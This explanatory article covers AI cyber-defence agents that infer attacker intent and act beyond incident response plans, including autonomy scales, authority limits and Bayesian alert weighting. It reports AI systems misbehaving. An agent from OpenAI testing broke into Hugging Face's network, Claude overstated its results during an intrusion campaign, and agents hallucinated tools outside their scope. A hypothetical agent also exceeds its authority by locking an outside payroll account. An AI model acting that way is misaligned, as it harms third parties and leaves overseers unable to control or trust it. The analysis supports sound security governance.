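# AI cyber-defence agents that infer an attacker's intent and act beyond the incident response plan

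## What are an incident response plan and an AI defence agent?

An incident response plan sets out in writing who does what, and with what authority, when an organisation's computer systems are attacked. Organisations write these plans in advance because an attack leaves little time to decide who may switch off a server. An AI defence agent is a system that reads security data, decides on a response and can carry it out with tools, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network. Simple agents follow steps that people wrote beforehand. Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also guess what an attacker wants and devise a response that nobody wrote in advance.

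*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of Special Publication 800-61, the widely used guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in Revision 3. It uses "event" for anything observable on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or the organisation's security rules. Much of the work is identifying which events belong to an incident, because they tend to look like any other event at first.

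### One alert, from detection to recovery

That work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. The SOC gets some of its information from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that detects suspicious behaviour and can block it. It also uses a security information and event management (SIEM) tool, which collects logs from across the network and raises an alert when they match a rule.

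In a test case from *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026), an attacker steals a finance analyst's password with a deceptive email and logs in to a finance workstation as the analyst. Over the next several minutes, the security tools raise separate alerts for odd use of PowerShell (a Windows tool for running commands), irregular requests to Kerberos (a system that checks identities on a network), and signs that someone is copying stored passwords. The account then requests and gets access to a database server it has never used. The server holds finance data, and the organisation rates its importance at 9 out of 10.

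Nobody in the SOC knows about the email. The staff see an account with a valid password being used in a new way, and a finance analyst who took over a colleague's reports that morning might trigger the same database alert. The copied passwords are harder to explain innocently, but the alert about them may be in a different queue.

Triage follows detection. A responder checks that the alert reflects a real incident and estimates how severe and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues recommend ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover, not by order of arrival.

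During investigation, responders reconstruct the order of events and look for the root cause. For the finance account, they would compare today's activity with past activity, check which systems the account is allowed to use, and probably call the analyst. They also need to examine computers without alerts, because an attacker found on one machine may be active on others.

Containment stops the attack from spreading, for example by isolating the workstation. In the next step, eradication, responders remove whatever the attacker left behind and close the weakness that let the attacker in. In recovery, they restore systems from clean backups, change passwords and confirm that everything works normally.

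Real incidents are less orderly than this. Responders sometimes delay containment to watch the attacker and learn more, and some steer the attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment built for observation. Nelson and colleagues want the legal department to discuss that tactic first, since an attacker left alone may break into other systems. They also note that when the previous edition came out in 2012, most organisations finished with an incident in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

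### What a plan contains and what a playbook adds

An incident response plan puts into practice a policy in which management sets the scope of incident response and assigns authority. One of the policy's most important provisions specifies which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Under the plan, incident handlers investigate and limit the damage, system owners advise on what to restore first, and lawyers, press officers and human resources staff join when needed. Senior leaders may keep the most disruptive decisions for themselves, such as shutting down a critical service.

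Plans also cover what happens when an incident is too much for the people handling it. Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalation, which generally means adding resources or time, from elevation, which means involving a higher level of management. The SOC would escalate if the finance account turned out to be one of forty stolen accounts, and elevate if stopping the attack meant taking the finance database offline at the end of the quarter.

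Many organisations hire outside firms to do some of this work, and the contract then has to state what the firm may do without asking, such as deactivating a service at once. Organisations therefore had to decide how far to trust others to act on their behalf even before AI agents existed.

A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps for one kind of incident. A playbook for stolen passwords might tell the responder to contact the user, end all open sessions, reset the password and review recent logins. People can follow a playbook by hand, or software can run it. Such software is usually called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). Automatic containment is quite ordinary. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider it for actions like quarantining malicious files, as long as incident handlers can still choose actions manually. In all these cases, a person decided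 beforehand what the action would be and what would trigger it.

### What containment breaks

Every containment action interferes with something that people use. This is usually worth it when responding to a real attack, but responding to a false positive (harmless activity mistaken for an attack) harms the organisation without any benefit.

| Action | What it does | What it breaks when used by mistake |
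|---|---|---|
| Isolating a computer | Cuts its network connections | The user cannot work; if the computer is a server, every program that relies on it fails |
| Disabling an account | Blocks all logins under that name | The person loses email, files and every other system; if software uses the account, scheduled jobs stop |
| Ending open sessions | Forces a new login | The user loses a few minutes and perhaps unsaved work |
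| Restricting privileges | Removes access to certain systems | Tasks that need the access fail, sometimes weeks later |
| Changing passwords and keys | Makes stolen ones useless | Programs that still hold the old ones fail until someone updates them |
| Blocking a network address | Stops traffic to and from it | Legitimate services at the same address become unreachable |
| Quarantining a file | Prevents it from running | A business application may stop working |
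| Shutting down a server | Halts everything on it | All its users lose the service, and evidence held in memory disappears |

How much a response disrupts the business depends on its target at least as much as on the action. Roy and Singh give isolating the finance workstation a business impact of 0.15, disabling the analyst's account 0.30, and monitoring alone zero. They set these values by rules of thumb, so the exact figures mean little, but the order is plausible because someone whose workstation is isolated can borrow another, while someone whose account is disabled can't use it on any machine. Isolating the database server would be far more disruptive than either, because everyone who depends on it would lose access at once.

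Security engineers treat keeping legitimate services running as a hard constraint. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) write in *COHORT* that a control that disrupts an attack but breaks legitimate services "is not deployable".

### Four kinds of defence agent

Frydman and colleagues sort defence agents by how they arrive at an action.

A scripted agent carries out a fixed sequence of steps and does no reasoning while it runs. Given the finance account's request, it might end the session and force a new login, and it would do the same for every account that matched the rule. Its behaviour is easy to predict and audit, but an attacker who learns the rule can plan around it.

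A planning agent uses a model of the network's current state and its own goals to build a sequence of actions. It could work out that the workstation reaches the database by a single route and then block that route. The plan depends on the model being accurate, so it fails if an engineer added a second route last week and nobody recorded it.

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error. Developers place the agent in a simulated network, known as a gym, and reward it when it keeps attackers out and services running. They repeat this until the agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found that gyms were rudimentary compared with real networks. An agent that does well in a gym can still do badly in a company, and it is hard to tell why it chose a particular action.

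Language-model agents start with general knowledge from their training text. They can read alerts from different tools, propose an explanation, suggest actions and give reasons in ordinary language. According to *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), this lets them adapt to new situations without extensive retraining, which earlier rule-based agents could not do. Their weakness is that they can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false output, so a defence agent may invent a threat or miss a real one.

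Developers often combine these approaches. Roy and Singh, for instance, use a language model to propose what the attacker might be doing, then a conventional program to check whether that is possible on the network.

### Why plans fall short

Nelson and colleagues call it "impossible" to write a procedure for every attack, and recommend documenting the most common incidents, plus a few urgent tasks such as rebuilding the main login system. They dropped detailed technical instructions from their own guidance because the details change too often for a fixed document. Software that runs playbooks has the same gap. Frydman and colleagues point out that even versions with AI assistance work within a set of playbooks that people maintain, and do not devise new defences. In the finance case, an organisation could easily have one playbook for odd PowerShell use and another for stolen passwords, but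 none for an attacker who combines them to reach a database.

The volume of alerts is a more mundane problem. Roy and Singh cite surveys in which large SOCs receive over 100,000 alerts a day and leave nearly 70% without further investigation. They also cite research that classes more than 70% of alerts as false positives or low priority. These numbers are rough because such surveys count alerts in different ways. People cannot read every alert, but an agent that contained every flagged account would mostly disrupt legitimate work.

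Defenders also need to act before the attacker has finished. Lohn and colleagues give the example of HermeticWiper, a program that makes computers unusable, which Russia released against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and published ways to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later, so the quick detection hardly helped those victims.

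Defenders have less time to respond when the attacker is itself an AI system. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had entered its internal network, taken credentials and spread through several clusters of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a log of more than 17,000 events. A week later, Moyo's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (2026) reported that the agent came from security testing at OpenAI. Criminals work at a similar pace. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

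The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defence at machine speed helps with detection and analysis. Language models helped to flag the intrusion, and the company then used them to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The case is weaker evidence for letting an agent contain an attack by itself. One of the company's remedies was an alerting system that reaches a human responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a prompt human response would have helped a good deal. Lohn and colleagues also accept that some situations do not need autonomous agents, because speed is not the limiting factor or existing defences already work. The argument for autonomous containment is strongest for attacks like HermeticWiper, where the damage may be complete before anyone can respond. The finance account is an intermediate case. Its alerts arrive over several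 minutes, so a responder could keep up if they were already at a desk rather than asleep at home.

### From military vehicles to language models

The idea of an agent that defends a network on its own took shape in military research. NATO set up a research group on the subject in 2016, and *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) set out a design for such an agent. It is meant for a vehicle, ship or drone that already has enemy software on its computers, with its radio links jammed and no security expert on board. The agent has five main functions: it senses its surroundings, plans and selects an action, carries the action out while monitoring the effects, collaborates with other agents when it can, and learns. It may take destructive actions only on the computer where it runs, under rules of engagement, and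 a remote controller can redirect it whenever communication allows.

Kott and colleagues admit that such an agent might "break" the computer it protects. They accept the risk because on a battlefield the alternative may be death or destruction. That reasoning does not apply well to a finance department, where a mistaken shutdown can easily do more harm than waiting a few minutes for a responder.

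By 2023 the field had grown, mostly around reinforcement learning. Lohn and colleagues wrote a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. They saw autonomous cyber defence as a future complement to human defenders. They said researchers had concentrated on detecting attacks and had largely neglected responding to them. They found no system in operational use and expected it would take years to get there.

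Language models changed the pace of cyberattacks before that of defence. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to run most of an intrusion campaign against roughly 30 organisations. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* recounts that people still set the objectives and had to check the results, because the model regularly overstated what it had achieved. In November 2026 Google's analysts described what they believe is the first hacking attack to run with no human involved at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system compared software before and after security updates to infer the flaw, then attacked automatically, though it left conspicuous traces.

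Published work on language-model defenders is more tentative. Roy and Singh tested their design on 5,000 recorded login events and a simulated network of 50 nodes, but never ran its containment actions for real. Frydman and colleagues went further by having agents write working commands for firewalls and switches, which they tested by replaying attacks on an emulated network. They left people to decide whether to install any of those defences on a live network.

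## When does an agent act beyond its plan?

An agent acts beyond its plan when it takes an action or combination of actions that no plan or playbook prescribes for the situation. Such an unscripted response may still be permitted, because what the plan prescribes is separate from what the agent has authority to do. Discussions of AI in security often confuse the two, partly because people use "autonomous" for both.

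The finance account is a good test case. It has just gained access to a database server it has never used, and a defence agent has to respond while the alert about copied passwords is in another queue.

### Five responses to the finance account

The agent might run a playbook. The alert about copied passwords triggers the playbook for stolen passwords, and the agent carries out its steps in order. Somebody wrote those steps for this kind of incident, so the agent is acting within the plan, even if nobody is supervising it.

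The agent might instead choose from a menu of approved responses. Suppose the plan lists four for a suspected stolen account: end its sessions, restrict its privileges, disable it or isolate the workstation. The agent sees that the analyst took over a colleague's reports this morning, so it restricts the account's privileges by removing access to the database and changes nothing else. This is also within the plan, because people approved every option for this situation, although they left the choice to the agent. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes software that enforces such a menu. The language model can only name a response from a closed list, and a separate program checks the request against rules. An attacker who hides instructions to the model in the log data can therefore trigger only actions that the rules allow.

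An agent goes beyond the plan when it combines approved actions in a new sequence, because people approved each action but nobody reviewed the sequence. For example, the agent might take isolation from the playbook for odd PowerShell use and the password reset from the one for stolen passwords, add a block on the route to the database, and choose the order itself. The order matters because if the agent resets the password while the attacker's tool is still running on the workstation, the analyst may log in there with the new password and the tool can copy that one too.

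An agent with general tools, such as a command line, can devise an action that is not on any list, which is clearly beyond the plan. For example, it might write a rule that lets the finance account read its usual tables but not copy out more than a hundred records an hour, so that work can continue if the user really is the analyst. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent that generates its own candidate actions, discards those that seem to lengthen the recovery, and plans again as new alerts arrive. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) argues for generated responses over playbooks, which depend on experts to set them up and tend to contain generic steps. That criticism is fair, but a generic step has usually had more testing than one a model has just written.

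The agent might also act on systems or people outside its authority. For example, it might guess that the analyst uses the same password at an outside payroll provider, log in there and lock the account. The provider never agreed to this, and it makes no difference to the provider whether a playbook told the agent to do it. An agent can therefore exceed its authority whether it is following the plan or going beyond it.

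### Silence, prohibition and authority

If a plan doesn't prescribe an action, it may either forbid the action or not mention it. The finance plan doesn't mention limiting how many records an account can copy, because nobody thought of it, so an agent that sets a limit is filling a gap in the plan. But the plan forbids taking the database offline at the end of the quarter without the finance director's approval, so an agent that does so without approval is breaking a rule, even if it has good reasons.

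Organisations have to decide whether an agent may take actions that the incident response plan doesn't mention. In industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and pipelines, NIST's guidance limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted, according to *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. This in effect bans automated containment actions that the plan doesn't mention.

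Microsoft takes a similar approach in the system that controls what AI agents may do to its cloud network. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* that the system refuses any operation its policies don't list. They consider this essential because agents regularly hallucinate that they have tools outside their scope and try to use them. The system wrongly refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations.

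One reason to ban any action the plan doesn't mention is that a list of prohibitions includes only what somebody thought of, and the worst action may not be on it. But a new attack may need a new response, which such a ban could block. An organisation can partly address both concerns with a general grant of authority, such as permission to make any reversible change to finance accounts. The agent could then limit those accounts' access to records, even though the plan doesn't mention that action.

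*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep online services running, defines an agent's authority formally. At each moment, the agent decides whether to run a query, carry out a test, act, call a person or stop. If it decides to act, the action must belong to the set *A*-allowed, which contains every action the agent may take at that moment without a new human decision. More evidence can make the agent more confident in its diagnosis, but it can't add actions to the set.

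An action can be authorised without being in the plan, such as limiting records under the general grant. The plan can also prescribe an action that the agent has no authority to take. Suppose the company moves the finance database to an outside provider whose contract allows only the provider's staff to disconnect it, and nobody updates the plan. An agent that follows the plan and disconnects the database exceeds its authority.

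An agent can also lose its authority while the plan stays the same. In Microsoft's system, an agent acts under a person's authority and can never do more than that person could. Malik and colleagues list as a drawback that the person needs an active session, which is awkward for incidents after hours. If the finance alert comes at night, the agent may lack the authority for a step it could have taken that afternoon.

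Their system also gives scripted playbooks more power than agents. Playbooks can have permission to change network devices because engineers have reviewed and tested every step. Agents can only read information from the devices, so an agent that finds a fix has to pass it to a suitable playbook. The system ran for eight months without an unauthorised change. This is good evidence that the permission checks work, but weaker evidence about the agents' judgement, because running a permitted playbook on the wrong device would not count as unauthorised.

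### What the autonomy scales measure

Several authors have tried to rate agents on a numbered scale. Most borrow from the levels for self-driving cars, which run from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for a security operations centre, based on how much of the work people still do. *Cybersecurity AI: The Dangerous Gap Between Automation and Autonomy* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) defines six, based on which parts of the job the AI can do. These six levels are mainly about penetration testing, in which an authorised attacker looks for weaknesses in a system. The levels in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* are based on the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision.

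| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches | *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything | No tools at all | Scores or ranks data |
| 1 | AI recommends, people decide | Tools carry out a person's commands | Summarises and recommends |
| 2 | AI acts after approval | AI suggests a plan, a person carries it out | Investigates by itself, read-only |
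| 3 | AI does defined tasks, people handle exceptions | AI runs whole attack sequences in well-defined scenarios | Carries out a limited action that a person approved |
| 4 | AI runs most functions, people audit | AI covers the whole job, including fixes, under oversight | Takes pre-approved, reversible actions by itself |
| 5 | (none) | AI does everything in all conditions | (none) |

Without knowing the scale, a buyer can't tell whether a "Level 3" product isolates computers by itself or needs a person's approval for each action.

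Other scales use different levels. Malatji (2025), in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, uses only three: assisted, augmented and autonomous. He has not yet tested the scheme in a working SOC. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reserves its top level for agents that can pass some of their authority to other agents, and places an agent that acts alone one level below, however drastic its actions.

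Mohsin and colleagues also express autonomy as a single number *A* between 0 and 1:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

*C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1. The two λs are weights. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty. A result of about 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to Level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 to Level 3, and 0.9 or more to Level 4.

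Suppose both weights and the trust are 0.5, and consider two jobs from the finance incident. Shutting down the database server is simple but risky, so *C* might be 0.2 and *R* 0.8. Tracing how the attacker got in is hard but only involves reading logs, so *C* might be 0.8 and *R* 0.2. Both jobs score 0.75, which is Level 3, so under the formula the agent would do either one by itself and call a person only for exceptions. But a mistake in shutting down the server would stop the finance department from working, while a mistake in tracing the attacker would waste some time.

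Another problem is that the formula gives full autonomy for any task, however risky, when trust (*T*) is 1. Mohsin and colleagues avoid this in their examples by assigning low trust to unfamiliar work, such as investigating a previously unknown flaw, although the formula doesn't require this.

### Rating capability apart from permission

These scales tend to mix what an agent can do with what its owner lets it do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so an agent that performs well on tasks also looks more autonomous. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, explains why capability and permission should be kept separate. Being able to run a warehouse by itself does not give a robot permission to work the same way in a care home, where the people around it are different.

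In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil turn this into a procedure with two ratings. Capability runs from C1 to C5. A C1 model or tool gives a result when called, a C3 agent completes tasks people define, a C4 agent works out the tasks from a goal, and a C5 agent could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other means of limiting the harm. At A4 people set goals and limits but don't watch the steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

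Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which limits its autonomy, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. They then consider the possible damage, whether people can undo it and who would answer for it, and choose an autonomy level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the organisation shouldn't deploy the system without redesigning it.

ExxonMobil has a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because a bad repair can corrupt other data further along. Another system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. They rate it C3 and allow it A2, because a wrong decision about equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

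Each specialist agent in the repair system is only C3 by itself. A supervising agent chains them together to find, diagnose and fix a gap, which makes the whole system C4. A company that approved each agent separately would therefore underrate the system.

### What a single number hides

The table below places the five responses to the finance account on each scale, assuming that nobody approves the action beforehand. The placements are approximate, particularly for Mayoral-Vilches, whose levels were not designed for defence.

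| Response | Mohsin and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches | *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a playbook | 3 | 1 | 4, if reversible | C1, acting at A3 |
| Picks from a menu | 3 | 3 | 4, if reversible | C3, acting at A3 |
| Combines approved actions | 3 or 4 | 4 | Off the scale, unless people approved the sequence | C4, acting at A3 or A4 |
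| Devises a new action | 4 | 4 | Off the scale | C4, acting at A3 or A4 |
| Exceeds its authority | No level | No level | Off the scale | Any C, no A permits it |

The playbook is the most awkward row because it scores high on scales that measure the absence of people and low on scales that measure intelligence. On the scale by Mohsin and colleagues, a new action that waits for approval would drop to Level 2, below a playbook that runs by itself, so an agent's level can fall as it moves further from the plan.

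Using two ratings helps, but playbooks still don't fit well. If a simple tool like a playbook is rated C1, it can go no higher than A1, where a person has to start every task. Yet companies routinely let playbooks contain attacks automatically, and Microsoft gives them more freedom than it gives its agents. Zheng and colleagues wrote their rules for AI agents, so the rules may not apply to playbooks. Still, Microsoft's practice suggests that predictability can justify more freedom than capability does, and neither rating measures predictability.

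None of the scales properly covers the payroll provider case, because they measure how independently an agent acts, and the problem in that case is whose account the agent locked. An agent that locked the account with an analyst's approval would rate as well supervised on every scale, even though the analyst had no right to approve the lock.

A matrix can record more of this, because it has a row for each kind of work and a separate autonomy level for each kind of action, such as reading, changing, sending and deleting. Authority is what the agent may do, and autonomy is how far it may do it without a person. For the finance account, the agent might read logs freely and isolate one workstation by itself, but wait for approval before it shuts down a server, and only draft messages to outsiders. If it writes a script whose effects nobody can predict, it needs approval for everything the script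 might touch, so many newly devised actions would need a person's approval. SACR's *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026), a market study, likewise recommends granting agents authority for specific response actions, as the evidence for each one allows. A matrix takes more work to maintain than a single number, and it would catch the payroll login only if its rows also list the systems the agent may touch.

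### How much do the products decide?

Sceptics think much of this is premature, because most products sold as autonomous still run predefined steps. Mayoral-Vilches distinguishes automation, which follows predefined steps, from autonomy, which means adapting to situations the designers never programmed. XBOW, an AI penetration tester, topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where people report security flaws for rewards. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Sceptics worry that customers who believe such labels will stop supervising systems that fail in situations they weren't programmed for, and attackers look for those situations.

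In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches put the best penetration testers at Levels 3 to 4. Attackers have since run at least one operation with no human at any stage, which Google's analysts described in November 2026. However, a single automated campaign is still well short of doing everything in all conditions.

Market analysts have also been cautious about defence products. Gartner's *Sangfor A3 SecOps*, which reprints a research note from October 2025, calls the claimed benefits of AI agents for SOCs "mostly unproven". In June 2026 Gartner placed these agents at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", according to Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* mentions repeated warnings about "agent washing", or selling ordinary software as agents. Vectra AI and Dropzone AI both sell AI security products, so they have little reason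 to exaggerate the doubts.

Fewer systems act on incidents than investigate them. SACR examined 18 products in depth and found that investigating and summarising incidents had become common, while carrying a case through to a controlled and verified response was far less consistent. Most of the systems in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* only analyse, advise or investigate, without changing anything. These findings don't show how many products follow fixed steps. That would be hard to count, because vendors publish little beyond marketing about how their agents work, as Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*.

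One agent built for a university security operations centre is hard to classify as scripted or free. It has a fixed set of functions, which can look things up but change nothing. However, it chooses which function to call next based on what the last one returned, so the steps of its investigation aren't scripted in advance. Analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, which suggests that it probably influences decisions it has no authority to make.

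The reply to the sceptics is that an agent can take over a decision without inventing a new action. In the finance account example, people have approved both restricting access to the database and disabling the account, but the agent chooses between them. Disabling the account disrupts the analyst's work far more, perhaps on the last day of the quarter. The agent also decides whether the evidence is strong enough to act at all. At least one company already sells an agent to make these decisions as well as analyse threats. In July 2026 SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reported the general release of an agent designed to contain threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high. The launch doesn't show how often the agent is right.

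The sceptics are probably right that few products devise new actions on live networks. Their claim that the rest run predefined steps is less certain, because it assumes that a person defined those steps. Gartner notes that some agents write a playbook's content themselves and then carry it out on other systems. If the finance agent did that, its log would show a playbook running step by step, even though no person had chosen the steps.

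## How does an agent work out what an attacker intends?

Before an agent chooses or writes a playbook, it needs an intent hypothesis, which is a testable guess about who is behind the activity it is responding to, what they want and what they will do next. For example, disabling a finance analyst's account is sensible if an attacker has the analyst's password, but it needlessly disrupts work if the analyst took over a colleague's reports that morning.

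Nobody can observe an attacker's intent directly, so defenders have to guess it from the actions they can see. *Learning about the adversary*, by Nadeem, Yang and Verwer, defines intent as the relationship between an adversary and their action, which gives some insight into the motive. Researchers have inferred traits such as loss aversion from hackers' own written accounts, but *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (2025) points out that defenders rarely have such accounts and must work from machine logs.

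The motive can also be one few defenders would think of. The Hugging Face intrusion came from a security test at OpenAI, though it looked like crime or espionage.

### From traces to goals

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour. A technique in ATT&CK is something an attacker does, such as copying stored passwords. A tactic is the immediate reason for doing it, such as getting hold of credentials. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the current version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, plus 479 more specific sub-techniques.

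An agent can use this vocabulary to get from a trace in the logs to a technique, and from the technique to a tactic. For the finance incident, the result might look like this:

| What the tools recorded | Possible technique | Possible tactic | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd use of PowerShell | Running commands through a built-in tool | Execution (running malicious code) | An IT department script |
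| Irregular Kerberos requests | Abusing login tickets | Credential access | A badly configured program |
| Signs of copied passwords | Copying credentials from memory or disk | Credential access | An authorised security test |
| First access to the database server | Using a valid account | Lateral movement (moving through the network) | New duties for the analyst |

Even identifying an attacker's technique from the traces it leaves is uncertain. Nadeem and colleagues note that ATT&CK's attack types are hard to link to particular alerts. Fixed rules can do some of the matching, but they often miss connections between events on different computers or at different times. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* therefore uses a language model to divide a network intrusion detector's logs into stages of behaviour and match those stages to ATT&CK.

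The same technique can also serve several tactics. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017, last revised May 2026) describes attackers who use working logins to enter a network, stay in it, gain higher permissions or avoid detection. They may avoid malware because a normal login is harder to notice. Very different groups do this. Carbanak used bank employees' logins to send itself millions of dollars, and Sandworm Team used valid accounts in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply.

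A tactic explains only one step of an attack, so the agent still has to guess the attacker's final aim. Someone who logs in to the finance database might want to copy payroll records, change a supplier's bank details or encrypt the server for ransom, and the login would look the same in all three cases.

These aims lead to different next steps, so the agent can test its guess. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* predicts the type and priority of the alerts that a suspected tactic would produce, then compares them with the alerts that arrive. If the attacker wants payroll records, the agent might expect large database queries followed by an outgoing transfer. If the attacker wants to change a bank account number, that would take only one small edit, and an agent that watched only for large transfers would miss it.

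Some of the attacker's actions leave no alert. Nobody in the finance incident has seen the deceptive email, for example. Nadeem and colleagues stress that an agent can't reconstruct such actions from alerts, and they recommend combining several sources. If an alert suggests that someone is stealing data, the agent should also check the computer's own logs to see whether anyone opened a sensitive file and sent it out. The sources may not match, because a computer that stops responding during an attack may also stop writing logs.

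### How much should an alert count?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence during an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it during harmless activity.

In an invented example, attackers are behind 1 in 1,000 sessions on finance accounts, so the odds of an attack before any alert are 1 to 999. An alert about access to an unfamiliar server is 90 times more likely in an attack than in a harmless session. After such an alert, the odds become 90 to 999, a probability of 90 ÷ (90 + 999), or about 8%. Although the alert is strong evidence, the session is still probably harmless.

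A second alert, about copied passwords, is independent of the first and 30 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. This raises the odds of an attack from 90:999 to 2,700:999, a probability of about 73%.

The same calculation is easier to follow using counts of whole sessions. Suppose the first alert appears in 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless sessions, and the second appears in 60% of attacks and 2% of harmless sessions.

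| Out of 100,000 sessions | Attacks | Harmless | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| With the first alert | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| With both alerts, if independent | 54 | 20 | 73% |
| With both alerts, if one always brings the other | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The last row shows what happens when both alerts have the same cause. Roy and Singh attach two flags to the finance account's request, one for an unusual Kerberos request and one for access across privilege levels. If the same request always sets both flags, the second is certain to appear once the first has, whether or not there is an attack. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 8%. An agent that multiplied by 30 would wrongly report 73%.

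Alerts from separate tools can also share a cause. If the company's security team was testing the finance network that morning, the test might have set off both the database alert and the password alert. In most cases, the second alert adds some evidence, but less than it would if the two were independent. If, given the first alert, the second is only three times as likely in an attack as otherwise, the probability of an attack rises to about 21%.

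In the table, only 54 of the 100 attacks produce both alerts, so an agent that waited for both would not respond to the other 46. How high the probability should be before the agent acts depends on how much a mistake would harm the organisation.

### Ignoring base rates

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is the base rate, which people tend to leave out. If an alert appears in 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless sessions, many people would assume it is right about nine times in ten.

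Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what this mistake means for security alarms. The example is a small site with a couple of dozen users and computers that write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If it raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms are false.

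The detection rate matters much less than the false alarm rate. If the better detector caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of its alarms that were real would fall only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

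The agent also needs a base rate, and the right one can change within an hour. Suppose several of the analyst's colleagues report a deceptive email that morning, and experience suggests that 1 in 50 finance sessions is now an attacker's. The first alert alone would then raise the probability to about 65%. A base rate calculated from last year's incidents would not reflect those reports.

### AgentSOC's three explanations

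In AgentSOC, a program checks the guesses of a language model, GPT-4 in Roy and Singh's test, against a graph of the network. The graph records which computers can reach each other and what each account may do. For the finance account, Roy and Singh give three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Confidence | Possible on this network? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker is using the password to move to the database server | 0.74 | Yes | A route exists, and the account's group has file-sharing access |
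| An attacker is abusing Kerberos tickets to gain higher privileges | 0.52 | On one condition | The server would need to hold higher-level credentials |
| A harmless misconfiguration | 0.21 | No | No service or scheduled task uses the account |

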